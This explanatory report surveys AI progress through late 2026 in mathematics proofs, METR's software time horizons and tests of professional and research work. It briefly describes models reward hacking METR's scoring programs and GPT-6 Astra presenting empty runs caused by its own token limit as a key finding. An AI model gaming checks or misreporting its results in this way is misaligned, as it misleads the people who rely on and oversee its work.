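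OpenAI tested its own models and reported their best scores at any effort setting. It had also paid for FrontierMath and seen many of the original problems, which could have helped its models. But it had no such influence over Claude, which also scored very high. Most of the published percentages would fit a set of 41 problems, in which case Astra missed one. The test can't measure further progress when scores are this close to the maximum.

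The same release included a new result on prime numbers. Mathematicians had known for over a decade that infinitely many pairs of primes lie at most 246 apart, and Julia Stadlmann had recently lowered the figure to 240. OpenAI lowered it to 186 with Astra's help.

### October and November 2026

On October 6 OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) estimates that OpenAI tried about 4,000 problems, for a success rate of 9%. The papers fully solve 63% of the 372 problems and settle special cases of another 27%. A typical result took about three hours of ordinary computing on OpenAI's service, which Leech and colleagues very roughly price at between $100 and $1,000. Complete Lean proofs accompanied 42% of the results. Within days OpenAI withdrew three proofs and repaired fourteen others, which is normal for new mathematics.

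The list of solutions stunned mathematicians. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Xiaolei Wu describes finding almost all the major open problems of group theory on the list. Wu had expected this to happen about a year later.

One October result concerned the Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann formulated in 1859. It is about the zeta function, which for numbers s above 1 is the sum

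ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + …

Mathematicians extend this function to complex numbers, which have a real and an imaginary part. The points where it equals zero determine how regularly the primes are spaced. Apart from some that are easy to find, these points all have a real part between 0 and 1, and the hypothesis is that this real part is always exactly 1/2. In October a model proved that it is never above 7/8. The number of primes below x therefore differs from the standard estimate by at most roughly x^(7/8), compared with roughly √x if the hypothesis is true. For x = 10^24, these limits are about 10^21 and 10^12.

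The next major result was a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* announced it on October 26. A model had found the proof on October 18, and OpenAI had a Lean version a day later. The result implies the famous Kakeya conjecture, which is about how little room a needle needs to turn through every direction. Mathematicians had settled the three-dimensional case only in 2025, and the new proof covers every dimension.

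On November 20 Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis, one of the Millennium problems that OpenAI's model had failed to solve in the summer. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean code. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) describes the four-page note that came with it. In the note, Alpöge credits Claude with the decisive idea, a way to imitate a method that had already worked for a related problem about curves. He says the work ran from October 6 to November 16.

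Volunteers checked the code within a day. Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certifies four things:

- The formal statement is the real Riemann hypothesis.
- The code compiles.
- The code proves that exact statement.
- Several independently written checking programs accept the proof.

Two of those checkers come with a formal proof that they can't accept a false one.

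The proofs of October and November involved different amounts of human help. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites a Quanta Magazine comparison, which found that most of OpenAI's results of October 6 came from a single prompt, while Alpöge, an expert, guided Claude through repeated rounds of work. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis therefore shows what a specialist and a model can do together, while the local smoothing proof is better evidence of what a model can do alone.

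Famous examples don't show how much faster mathematics as a whole is moving. *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) suggests a crude measure, the rate at which problems on existing lists get solved. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) applies this measure to open problems ranked by how often papers mention them. Of the 100 most-discussed problems, 32 were solved in the six months to early December 2026, compared with fewer than 32 from 1992 to 2025 and at most four in any single year before.

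In the same count, counterexamples, which a computer might find by trying many cases, made up a fifth of AI results among the top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. They made up a similar share, 21%, of OpenAI's October 6 release. These figures are some evidence against the suspicion that AI mostly finds counterexamples.

### Why mathematics moved so fast

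Much of the speed came from reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check. Companies rarely publish how they train their leading models, but in 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek described a version of the method that many developers have since used. Slightly simplified, one round of training works like this:

1. A program picks a problem with a known answer, such as 17 × 23 = 391.
2. The model writes eight attempts, which differ because it chooses its words partly at random.
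3. The program compares each final answer with 391 and gives a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Suppose two attempts are right, so the average reward is 0.25.
4. The program subtracts the average from each reward. Right attempts get 0.75 and wrong ones get −0.25.
5. Training adjusts the model's parameters so that the words in the right attempts become more likely and the words in the wrong attempts less likely, in proportion to these numbers.

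To see the effect, imagine that the model knows one method that always works and one that always fails, and that it picks the working one with probability p. An average round then changes the log-odds of picking it by

change in ln(p / (1 − p)) = step size × p × (1 − p)

With p at 25% and a step size of 1, one round raises p to about 29%. After 18 rounds, p passes 90%. No person has to explain the method that works or know what it is.

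If all eight attempts fail or all eight succeed, every reward equals the average, and the model learns nothing from that problem. The model learns fastest when it succeeds about half the time, so developers need problems that match its current level. Mathematics has problems at every level, from the one about Natalia's clips to those in the Olympiad and beyond. This training can help only if the model already succeeds occasionally, which depends on what it learned in pretraining.

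Checking only the final answer can miss bad reasoning, and it doesn't work for most research problems, which ask for a proof rather than a number. The proof checker Lean overcomes both limitations, provided that someone has stated the theorem correctly. The model writes a proof in Lean and is rewarded if the checker accepts it. Google DeepMind trained AlphaProof this way. But Lean can't fully explain AI models' progress in mathematics, since the gold-medal systems of 2025 wrote their proofs in ordinary language and human judges graded them.

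Quick checks are also useful after training, because they let a company try thousands of problems and keep only the successes. More than nine in ten of OpenAI's 4,000 problems produced no result. If an expert had needed one working day to assess the model's work on each problem, assessing all of them would have taken about 16 years at 250 working days a year. In office research, where only an expert can judge a report, both training a model and finding its successes are much harder.

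### Years, not weeks

The time AI took to cross the human range in mathematics depends on where one starts and stops, as it did in Go.

| Start | End | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Slightly below schoolchildren on word problems, October 2021 | Proof of the local smoothing conjecture, October 2026 | 5 years |
| Slightly below schoolchildren on word problems, October 2021 | Olympiad gold, July 2025 | 3 years 9 months |
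| Above the doctoral student on MATH, June 2022 | Above the Olympiad medalist on MATH, September 2024 | 2 years 3 months |
| Olympiad gold, July 2025 | Proof of the local smoothing conjecture, October 2026 | 1 year 3 months |

Five years is the best estimate for the whole range, because only that period begins near the bottom of the range and ends with a problem that the best mathematicians had failed to solve. It may be slightly too short, since the weakest adults would probably score below a group of schoolchildren. The comparison on MATH uses one test throughout, but it rests on two people and leaves out anyone weaker than a doctoral student and any problem harder than those in a school contest.

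Even the shortest time in the table is much longer than the "weeks or hours" that Yudkowsky had in mind in 2008, but it fits within the two years that he later said would still be fast enough for his argument. Progress was also slower than in Scott Alexander's hard takeoff, in which an AI goes within a month from the level of a cow to proving the Riemann hypothesis and starting to build a ring around the sun. The actual work on the hypothesis alone took 41 days, and it began with a model that was already one of the best in the world. Getting from schoolchildren's arithmetic to the proof took AI about sixty times as long as Alexander's month.

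On the other hand, five years is about a tenth of the 49 years that machines needed in chess. The gap between the winner and the median entrant in the Putnam competition shows that the human range in mathematics is wide, so faster progress probably explains most of this difference. AI improved quickly because companies found a training method that suits mathematics and spent heavily on it. This progress came from a series of new models, whereas Yudkowsky's figure of weeks or hours was for a machine that improves itself.

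### Solving problems and understanding them

All these dates assume that the task is to find proofs. In *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, Yates (2026) expects people to look back on that proof as the moment they realized that AI had overtaken humans in mathematics. But many leading mathematicians would not describe their work as finding proofs, and AI has not clearly reached the top of the human range in mathematics as they practice it.

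On September 11, 2026, Terence Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, published the statement *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accepted that AI can now solve major problems, but argued that companies harm mathematics by treating famous problems as a benchmark. In their view, solving a problem is only a proxy for the real goal, understanding. The proxy worked well for centuries because people who solve a hard problem usually come to understand something new and can teach it to others. In June, Peter Scholze, another Fields medalist, had made the same point about the goal of research in IMA's *AI is challenging the core values of mathematics*.

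The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is an extreme example of what they had in mind. Alpöge and Claude drafted a version in ordinary prose, but it ran to more than 250,000 pages and Alpöge decided not to publish it. He admits he has not yet mastered large parts of the argument. Maier points out that nobody can explain the proof from beginning to end, though Alpöge expects mathematicians to simplify it greatly. OpenAI similarly described its own October manuscripts as "a form of raw research data" and asked outside experts to organize groups to study them.

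Mathematicians also have to work out what the good conjectures are in the first place, as Nicholas Williams stressed in another of the reactions that Proofs and Prompts collected. The blogger dynomight (2026), in *Scattered thoughts on how doing math feels these days*, estimates that AI makes them about 50% more productive at mathematics, although it often does in minutes what used to take them hours. At that rate, work takes two-thirds as long as before, so if the parts that AI does now take almost no time, they used to make up about a third of the work. The rest includes thinking of theorems, reorganizing the argument and understanding it.

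No benchmark measures understanding the way Lean checks a proof, so nobody can date AI's progress towards it. The medalists' objection is a good reason not to equate solving problems with doing mathematics, but a proof can be valuable before anyone understands it. Thousands of published results assumed the Riemann hypothesis, and mathematicians can now rely on them without that assumption.

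## The length of software tasks AI can finish

Programs can check code by running it, so companies train models to write software much as they train them to solve mathematics problems. Software also has a record of progress that mathematics lacks. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates AI systems, has measured the *time horizon* of models released since 2019. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes with a stated probability, usually 50%, where length is the time a skilled human needs. Researchers can use time horizons to test the common claim that AI is weak at long tasks and to see whether progress has been smooth or sudden.

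### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. METR starts with self-contained tasks that have a clear test of success, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person about a second, while one that takes several hours might involve debugging a complex system in which each fix reveals a new problem. In January 2026 the collection had 228 tasks, each with a program that scores the result.

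METR pays professionals, who have about five years of relevant experience on average, to do these tasks as quickly as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the AI. Each task typically has about four human attempts, according to Nguyen and Fithian (2026), *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, a statistical reanalysis of METR's data. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, which gives unusually slow people less weight than an ordinary average does. For times of one hour and four hours, the geometric mean is √(1 × 4) = 2 hours, while the ordinary average is 2.5.

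The AI then attempts each task six times, using software that lets it run commands and see the results. Reviewers look for runs in which the AI tricked the scoring program, and correct those scores. Finally, METR fits a curve that relates the AI's chance of success, p, to the human time for a task, t:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here h is the 50% horizon, because a task with t = h gives p = 1/2. The number b determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The curve has the same shape as the Elo curve, with the logarithm of human time in place of the opponent's rating.

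Suppose a model has h = 12 hours and b = 0.6. Its 80% horizon is the task length t at which p = 0.8. This requires (t/h)^b = 0.25, so t = 12 × 0.25^(1/0.6), or about 1.2 hours. On the same curve, the model has a 66% chance of finishing a four-hour task and a 30% chance of finishing a 48-hour one.

A 12-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, not how long the model works. METR finds that AI is typically several times faster than people on tasks it completes. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems don't count as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could each do one. The human times are for someone new to the project, such as a freelancer. An employee who already knows the code would often need less time.

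### From two seconds to a work week

METR's series begins with GPT-2, which could do tasks that take a person about two seconds. Seven years later, Claude Opus 4.6 could do tasks that take a person about 12 hours, which is about 21,600 times as long.

| Model | Released | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | About 2 seconds |
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | About 9 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | About 4 minutes |
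| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | About 5 hours 20 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Measured in May 2026 | At least 16 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | About a work week |

The later estimates are much less certain than the earlier ones. METR first gave Opus 4.6 a horizon of 14.5 hours, then found a mistake in its curve-fitting and lowered the figure to about 12 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, which is wide because the collection contained few tasks that the model couldn't do. When METR added Mythos Preview in May, it warned that any measurement above 16 hours was unreliable.

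METR needed longer tasks and introduced them in its November 20, 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that this length doubles about every 3.6 months. At that rate, it grows about tenfold a year (2^(12/3.6) ≈ 10).

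The new figure fits the earlier ones. Astra came out about seven months after Opus 4.6. If task length starts at 12 hours and doubles every 3.6 months, it reaches 12 × 2^(7/3.6), or about 46 hours, in that time, which is slightly more than a 40-hour week.

Growth was slower in the first years of the series. In January 2026 METR recalculated the trend for several periods after enlarging its collection from 170 tasks to 228.

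| Period | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| From 2019 | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| From 2023 | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| From 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold |
| November 2026 update | 3.6 months | 10-fold |

The short periods contain few models, so their growth rates depend heavily on which tasks METR uses. The old task collection gave a doubling time of 109 days from 2024 onward, compared with 89 days for the new one. But both collections show faster growth in recent years.

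Forecasts have been both too high and too low. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) recalls having seen reasonable arguments for very fast progress in 2025, which might have meant a horizon of eight hours by that August. GPT-5 reached a little over two hours. In January 2026, Cotra's median forecast for the end of the year was 24 hours. By early March, after the Opus 4.6 result, Cotra considered that much too low and guessed that the horizon would be over 100 hours by December. The work week that METR reported in November falls between Cotra's two forecasts.

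For checkable software work, a claim that AI is weak at long tasks goes out of date within months. In 2023, GPT-4 could finish tasks of about four minutes half the time. By late 2026, the best models could do the same with tasks of about 40 hours. Cotra also mentions projects beyond METR's collection, in which AI agents wrote a web browser and a C compiler. These would take one person weeks or months, although the agents' results were imperfect.

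These results don't carry over to all work. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that models still fell short of people on the tasks requiring judgment that METR added in November. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) puts the horizons extrapolated from METR's chart, at 80% success, at 33 times those OpenAI found in its own work and 41 times those Google found in its own.

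### Reliability at shorter lengths

A model that succeeds half the time on tasks of a given length succeeds 80% of the time only on much shorter ones. GPT-5's 80% horizon was 25 minutes, less than a fifth of its 50% horizon, according to tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*. METR's February estimates for Opus 4.6, before the correction, were 14.5 hours at 50% and 1 hour 3 minutes at 80%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had completed hour-long tasks half the time about a year earlier, so on these figures models took about a year to go from 50% to 80% success on tasks of that length.

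The 50% horizon rose more than sixfold from GPT-5 to Opus 4.6, while the 80% horizon rose only two and a half times. This could mean models are attempting harder work without becoming much more dependable at easy work, though METR changed its tasks between the two measurements and describes the long-run trends at 50% and 80% as very similar. Nguyen and Fithian also found that using the same steepness for every model's curve predicts success on unseen tasks better, by nearly all their criteria, than using a separate steepness for each. With a shared steepness, the 80% horizon is always the same fraction of the 50% horizon, so the widening gap may be partly noise.

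Errors in the human times also exaggerate the gap. If METR lists a ten-hour task as taking one hour, an AI that fails it will look unreliable at one-hour tasks. If METR lists a one-hour task as taking ten, an AI that completes it will look better at long tasks than it is. METR (2026) estimated that correcting such errors might lower the best models' 50% horizons by about 30% and raise their 80% horizons by about 20%, though both figures are very uncertain. In the worked example, these corrections would change the horizons to 8.4 and 1.4 hours, reducing the ratio between them from ten to about six.

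Repeated attempts help less than a 50% success rate suggests, because a model usually either keeps succeeding at a task or keeps failing. If each attempt were like a coin toss, six attempts would produce at least one success on 98% of tasks. On tasks between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest, so trying again could help only with the last group. In METR's data as a whole, all of a model's attempts at a task had the same result in 83% of cases. Nguyen and Fithian calculated that the figure would have been about 60% if the attempts had been independent.

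Whether a 50% success rate is good enough depends on who checks the work. A reader of *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, an essay on Gary Marcus's blog, wrote that a 50% chance on a 16-hour task is extremely useful to a programmer who reviews each result and discards the failures. For work that goes straight to customers, the reader thought the rate had to be between 95% and 99.9%. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon because measuring one would take many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result. On the example curve, the 99% horizon would be about 20 seconds, but that estimate is too far from the middle of the curve to be trustworthy.

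### Weaknesses in the measurements

Human times are least reliable for long tasks, which matter most for the newest models. Of the 31 tasks lasting eight hours or more in the January 2026 collection, METR had measured human times for only five, and the other 26 had estimates. According to Faisal, most of the human times in the November update are estimates. Some evidence of long-task ability doesn't depend on the exact times, however. Cotra counts 19 software tasks in the earlier collection that would take a person more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least once and four on every attempt.

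METR's human times also leave out people who tried and failed. If two of four professionals finish a task in three hours and the other two give up after eight, METR records three hours and so treats the task as no harder than one all four finished in that time. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* argues for comparing AI with human success rates, since it is odd to count AI's failures but not people's.

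*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested how much such problems matter. Allowing for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%. A systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between people would make the horizons too long or too short by a factor of 2.3. Yet the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, because an error that affects all models alike shifts the whole series up or down without changing its slope. The slope could still be wrong if METR gave the harder tasks to stronger professionals, because the times for those tasks would then be too short compared with the rest. ErnestScribbler lacked the data to check this.

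Some successes are also illegitimate, because a model can learn to satisfy the scoring program without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. METR's reviewers correct such scores when they find them, and in January 2026 METR changed or removed some tasks partly because they were too easy to cheat on. The reviewers can miss cases, so the horizons may still reflect some false successes.

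A few tasks can have a large influence on a model's measured horizon. *How to game the METR plot* (shash42, 2025) counts only six tasks between two and four hours in METR's original collection, mostly hacking contests. A company could have raised its model's horizon by training it for such contests. When METR enlarged the collection, GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, to 3 hours 34 minutes, and that of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. The software around the model made less difference. On the original tasks, METR measured 94 minutes for OpenAI's o3 with its old software and 78 with its new, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from 122 to 164. The changes for o3 and Claude are within the margins of error, as is the rise for GPT-5, but the fall for GPT-4 is not.

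Human time is also an uneven measure of how hard tasks are for AI. METR's chart gives equal space to equal multiples of human time, so the step from 3 minutes to 30 looks as large as the step from 30 minutes to 5 hours. To test whether these steps are equally hard, Nguyen and Fithian estimated the difficulty of each of the 228 tasks from the successes and failures of 26 models, then fitted a flexible curve relating difficulty to human time. Difficulty rose fairly steadily with the logarithm of human time over most of the range, but hardly rose at all between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. They saw no reason to expect the same pattern in tasks longer than those in the collection.

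This greatly affects some models' horizons, because a small gain in ability can move a model across most of the flat stretch. But it barely changes the overall trend. When Nguyen and Fithian plotted each model's estimated ability directly, on a suitable scale, the result was nearly identical to METR's chart. The steady improvement is therefore better established than any particular model's horizon.

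### Whether smooth growth can be a quick crossing

METR's series shows no AI whose horizon shot up within weeks, as it would have in a hard takeoff of the kind Yudkowsky described. The series follows a straight line on a logarithmic scale, and this regularity is real because METR doesn't use release dates to calculate a model's horizon. ryan_greenblatt noted that progress in 2025 involved no very large jumps, even though companies had greatly expanded reinforcement learning and trained several models much bigger than GPT-4. This record fits the smooth growth Christiano expected better than the sudden jump Yudkowsky expected.

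Smooth growth can still be fast. At tenfold a year, going from an hour to a 40-hour work week takes 1.6 years. The models took about that long, from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's one-hour horizon in early 2025 to Astra's work-week horizon in September 2026. An employer who found AI useless for tasks over an hour would have had about nineteen months of warning. That is short for people planning a career, but far longer than the weeks in the hard takeoff story.

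An exponential curve may also result partly from the choice of unit. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) describes a simple model in which a task consists of n steps and the AI gets each one wrong with probability e. The chance of completing the whole task is (1 − e)^n. Setting this to 50% gives

n ≈ 0.69 / e

An AI that makes an error in 1% of steps can complete a 69-step task about half the time. If its error rate falls to 0.1%, it can complete a task of about 690 steps equally often. This progress can look slow when measured by accuracy per step, which rises from 99% to 99.9%, or fast when measured by task length, which grows tenfold, as with Scott Alexander's two IQ scales. Error rates tend to fall as a power law in the amount of computing used for training, so if that amount grows exponentially, the length of task AI can complete will too.

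The simple model doesn't fully fit METR's results. If every step carried the same risk of failure, the 80% horizon would be about a third of the 50% horizon, or nearly four hours for a model with a 50% horizon of 12 hours. In the February estimates for Opus 4.6, the 80% horizon was less than a tenth of the 50% horizon. Tasks must therefore differ in more than their number of steps. Some long tasks probably contain a step that a particular model can't do at all, which would also explain why models often fail the same task on every attempt.

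Progress can also be judged by how quickly models become reliable at a given task. MIT FutureTech's *New MIT research overturns prior view* (2026) describes METR's results as evidence that models can go from almost never succeeding to almost always succeeding within a few years, a pattern that the MIT research calls into question. For a task of fixed length to go from a 10% chance of success to a 90% chance, the odds must rise from 1:9 to 9:1, a factor of 81. With b = 0.6 in METR's formula, the horizon must then grow by a factor of 81^(1/0.6), or about 1,500, which takes a little over three years at tenfold a year. With a steeper curve, where b = 1, it would take about 1.9 years.

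### Why human time does not measure human ability

None of these figures is a crossing time, because METR's scale doesn't show where the human range begins or ends. The human times all come from skilled professionals. A person who has never programmed would fail most of the tasks, including many that take an expert only a few minutes. A world-class programmer might finish a 12-hour task in four hours, but that doesn't show which tasks the programmer could do that the other professionals couldn't.

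Differences in programmers' speed don't show how quickly AI will pass through the human range, because speed and time horizon are different quantities. In Prechelt's data, the slower half of programmers typically took about twice as long as the faster half, but they eventually finished the same tasks, so their horizons weren't necessarily half as long. So although AI's horizon doubles every 3.6 months, AI won't necessarily pass from the slower half to the faster half in that time. To place AI within the human range, researchers would have to give tasks of many lengths to beginners, ordinary professionals and the best programmers, then fit a success curve for each group. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* proposes comparing AI with the success rates of METR's professionals, which would provide one point within the human range but neither of its ends.

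For very long tasks, the time a person needs may even stop being a good measure of difficulty. One person might need ten hours to count how often *Anna Karenina* mentions a horse, but 300 people with about a page each could do it in a minute. METR avoids such tasks because they are really many short ones. Cotra argues that software projects become more like these tasks as they get longer. Splitting the repair of one small bug among several people doesn't help, but a team can split up a month's work, and almost has to split up a project that would take one person years. Cotra's colleague Tom Cunningham therefore suggested measuring a task by how long a large team would need.

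If long projects divide cleanly, an AI that can reliably do 80-hour tasks could in principle do projects of any size, with some copies planning and others doing the pieces. The length of the tasks it can finish, measured by how long they would take one person, would then rise sharply without a comparable increase in ability. Cotra doubts that this will fully work, because dividing a six-month project so precisely that nobody needs to understand the whole might be a two-month task. Reliability is another obstacle. If a project has ten pieces and an AI has an independent 80% chance of completing each, it will complete all ten only about 11% of the time unless something finds and fixes the failures.

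Outside software, the time a task takes humans can be a poor guide to how hard it is for AI, even for short tasks. Nguyen and Fithian cite METR's finding that human time poorly predicted AI's success on tasks about understanding video, and a similar result by Mertens and colleagues for a broad range of economically relevant tasks. METR has found that time horizons grew roughly exponentially in several other fields, but from very different starting points. It expects a single generation of models' time horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks.

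## Professional work and AI research

Most of METR's tasks come with a program that scores the result, but much professional work does not. Deciding whether a chart shows what it is meant to show or whether an experiment is worth running is a *judgment task*, a task that lacks fast, clear feedback and whose results only an expert can assess. In 2026, several organizations published results on how well AI does such work. The results also matter for takeoff, because AI research includes many judgment tasks, and an AI that can't do them will need people's help to improve itself.

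### Epoch AI's own work

In February 2026 Anson Ho, a senior researcher at Epoch AI, tried to hand his job over to AI. It failed all the tasks he gave it, though he forecast that this would change by the end of the decade. Epoch AI then built a larger test from work its staff do regularly, such as planning research projects and designing graphics. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) explain that models had to gather context and use tools as an employee would. People graded the results against a rubric, a list of requirements that a human colleague's work would also have to meet. A score of 100% means Epoch AI could leave the task to AI.

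In the October round, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra shared the lead with an average of 65%. Epoch AI published a second round with newer models on November 17. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models met the employee standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%.

These two models nearly tie on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that their predecessors did too, with GPT-6 Astra scoring 166 and Fable 5.1 scoring 164. Yet models that nearly tied on the index had equal scores on office work in October and a 17-point gap in November. Someone choosing between the two models for Epoch AI's work would have learned little from the index.

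In one of the October tasks, GPT-6 Astra had to run a pilot experiment, a small trial before a larger study, to evaluate other language models. Astra set too low a limit on how much text the models could produce (the token budget), and 22% of the runs returned no answer. It presented these empty runs as a key finding about what the models could do. A careful researcher would have asked why the runs were empty, raised the limit and started again.

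Nothing had crashed, so an automatic check for crashes would have passed the experiment. But the error could have ruined the result. If the models would have answered 70% of the questions correctly with enough room, and the empty runs were spread at random, counting those runs as failures would have lowered the measured score to about 55% (0.78 × 70%).

In October, the models came up with promising research directions but had trouble turning them into workable experiments. Even with many examples of Epoch AI's graphic style, Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered chart, while a human designer produced a simple one. In November, Hong found that models doing research tasks reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings.

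The models also preferred their own output to better human work. This is a serious weakness because it removes an easy way to improve results, which is to make many attempts and keep the best. A proof checker can pick out the one attempt that worked, but a model that writes twenty drafts of a research plan gains little if it can't tell which is best.

The models that scored 65% may have met the easier requirements, so the score doesn't mean that two-thirds of a job is ready for automation. Hong and colleagues note that Epoch AI would have rejected or sent back all of the October results if an employee had submitted them. Someone still has to find the mistakes, which can take as much expertise as doing the work.

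On the other hand, the lack of any passes in November partly reflects how Epoch AI maintains the test. It had already dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and its staff now partly automate that step. If Epoch AI removes tasks once AI can do them, the remaining ones will always make AI look unready. Two Claude models also analyzed a data center as well as a contractor would, though not as well as an employee. The test covers only one small organization, whose standards include habits that a skilled newcomer would also need time to learn.

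### Freelance projects and conflicting rankings

Tests on freelance work give a lower estimate of what AI can do unaided. The Remote Labor Index consists of 240 real freelance projects in 23 fields, according to a reader of Epoch AI's October results. Human evaluators compare the AI's work on each project with a paid professional's, and the automation rate is the share of projects on which they judge the AI's work to be at least as good. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives the results up to July 2026.

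| | Automation rate |
|---|---|
| Best AI agent when the benchmark came out | 2.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.17% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |

The best rate rose more than sixfold, but the three newest models also had better software around them, so the models themselves may account for only part of the gain. Even Fable 5 fell short of the professional on about five projects in six. The same reader reported that 45.6% of the earlier failures were complete but below professional standard, and another 35.7% were incomplete or malformed. Incomplete or malformed work should be easier to fix, because a program can often detect a missing or broken file.

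Another test of professional work reversed Epoch AI's ranking. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers AI and chips, built a benchmark of 206 tasks in eleven fields, including law, finance, biology and chip design. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first overall in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, though they called it bad at software engineering. The two results need not conflict, since analyzing a data center and designing a chip are different jobs. But they show that "professional work" is too broad a category for one ranking, even among models that score similarly on general benchmarks.

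### Designing evaluations and scoring arguments

In their November 2026 update, Kinniment and colleagues at METR added judgment tasks that matter for automating AI research. In one, which is part of METR's own work, models designed new evaluations of AI, and METR researchers scored the designs. In another, models scored philosophical arguments.

Newsroom America, retelling an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that METR's employees considered none of the designs useful. According to another summary, METR called some of them "borderline-useful". The accounts differ on how close the best designs came, though in both of them no design was clearly good enough. The difference matters for forecasting, because if some designs were borderline in November, models could produce useful ones within a generation or two. Comparing the models' designs with people's would also help, because many human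 proposals fail too.

The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. This weakness is different from the one that a time horizon measures, because scoring an argument doesn't require managing a long project. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies AI evaluation, told MIT Technology Review that he was not surprised that models fell short on open-ended tasks.

*Benchmarking Real Work* argues that benchmarks contain too few of these hard-to-grade tasks and may therefore overstate how well AI does long work. It proposes an easier way to collect them. An engineer saves a copy of a project and a rough specification before starting a real task. After the engineer finishes, an AI writes a full specification and the grading conditions. Because the engineer has just done the work, checking those conditions or grading another AI's attempt directly takes much less effort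 than grading the task from scratch.

### Agents at OpenAI and Google

AI companies can observe how their own researchers use AI instead of inventing tasks. In September, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had built an automated "research intern", meaning a system that can do clearly specified research work under human direction, including some tasks that would take a skilled researcher several days. In mid-August, OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out work in many steps, ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day that a human in its research organization worked. The median researcher used over $600 worth of AI a day at the prices customers pay. In November, Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) put the top figure at $23,000 a day.

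These figures measure how much AI the company used, but the effect on research is harder to establish. OpenAI's researchers wrote code faster and ran more experiments each, but they also had much more computing power than in 2025. They posted fewer requests for technical help on one of the main internal channels. Several teams noticed falling attendance at their troubleshooting office hours, and one ended its sessions to work on other improvements.

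OpenAI sorted the agents' output using Epoch AI's list of over sixty tasks in AI research. The list runs from deciding what to work on, through building and running experiments, to communicating the results. Agents were doing more of everything than in January, but high-level planning was still a minimal part of their output. People still chose the research priorities and judged which results to pursue.

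A second report in November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), focused on the agents' uneven abilities. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the share of tasks that agents completed without human intervention.

| Estimated time for a human | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

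The rates differed even more by type of task. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing the software that serves finished models to users. A computer can run and test such software, so a lack of automatic checks can't fully explain why AI does badly at some tasks. This code may be difficult partly because it has to fit into a large system where speed and reliability both matter.

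OpenAI's definition of a research intern allows for human direction, so its announcement of one is compatible with a 35% success rate on tasks of four to eight hours. According to its September data, over half of the successful tasks of that length in the previous six months involved at least one human intervention, though a model that needs correcting can still save a researcher time.

Google reached a more reserved conclusion about its own research. Its October safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), found no significant acceleration of AI research and development as a whole, although AI was automating some parts of the process with people still involved.

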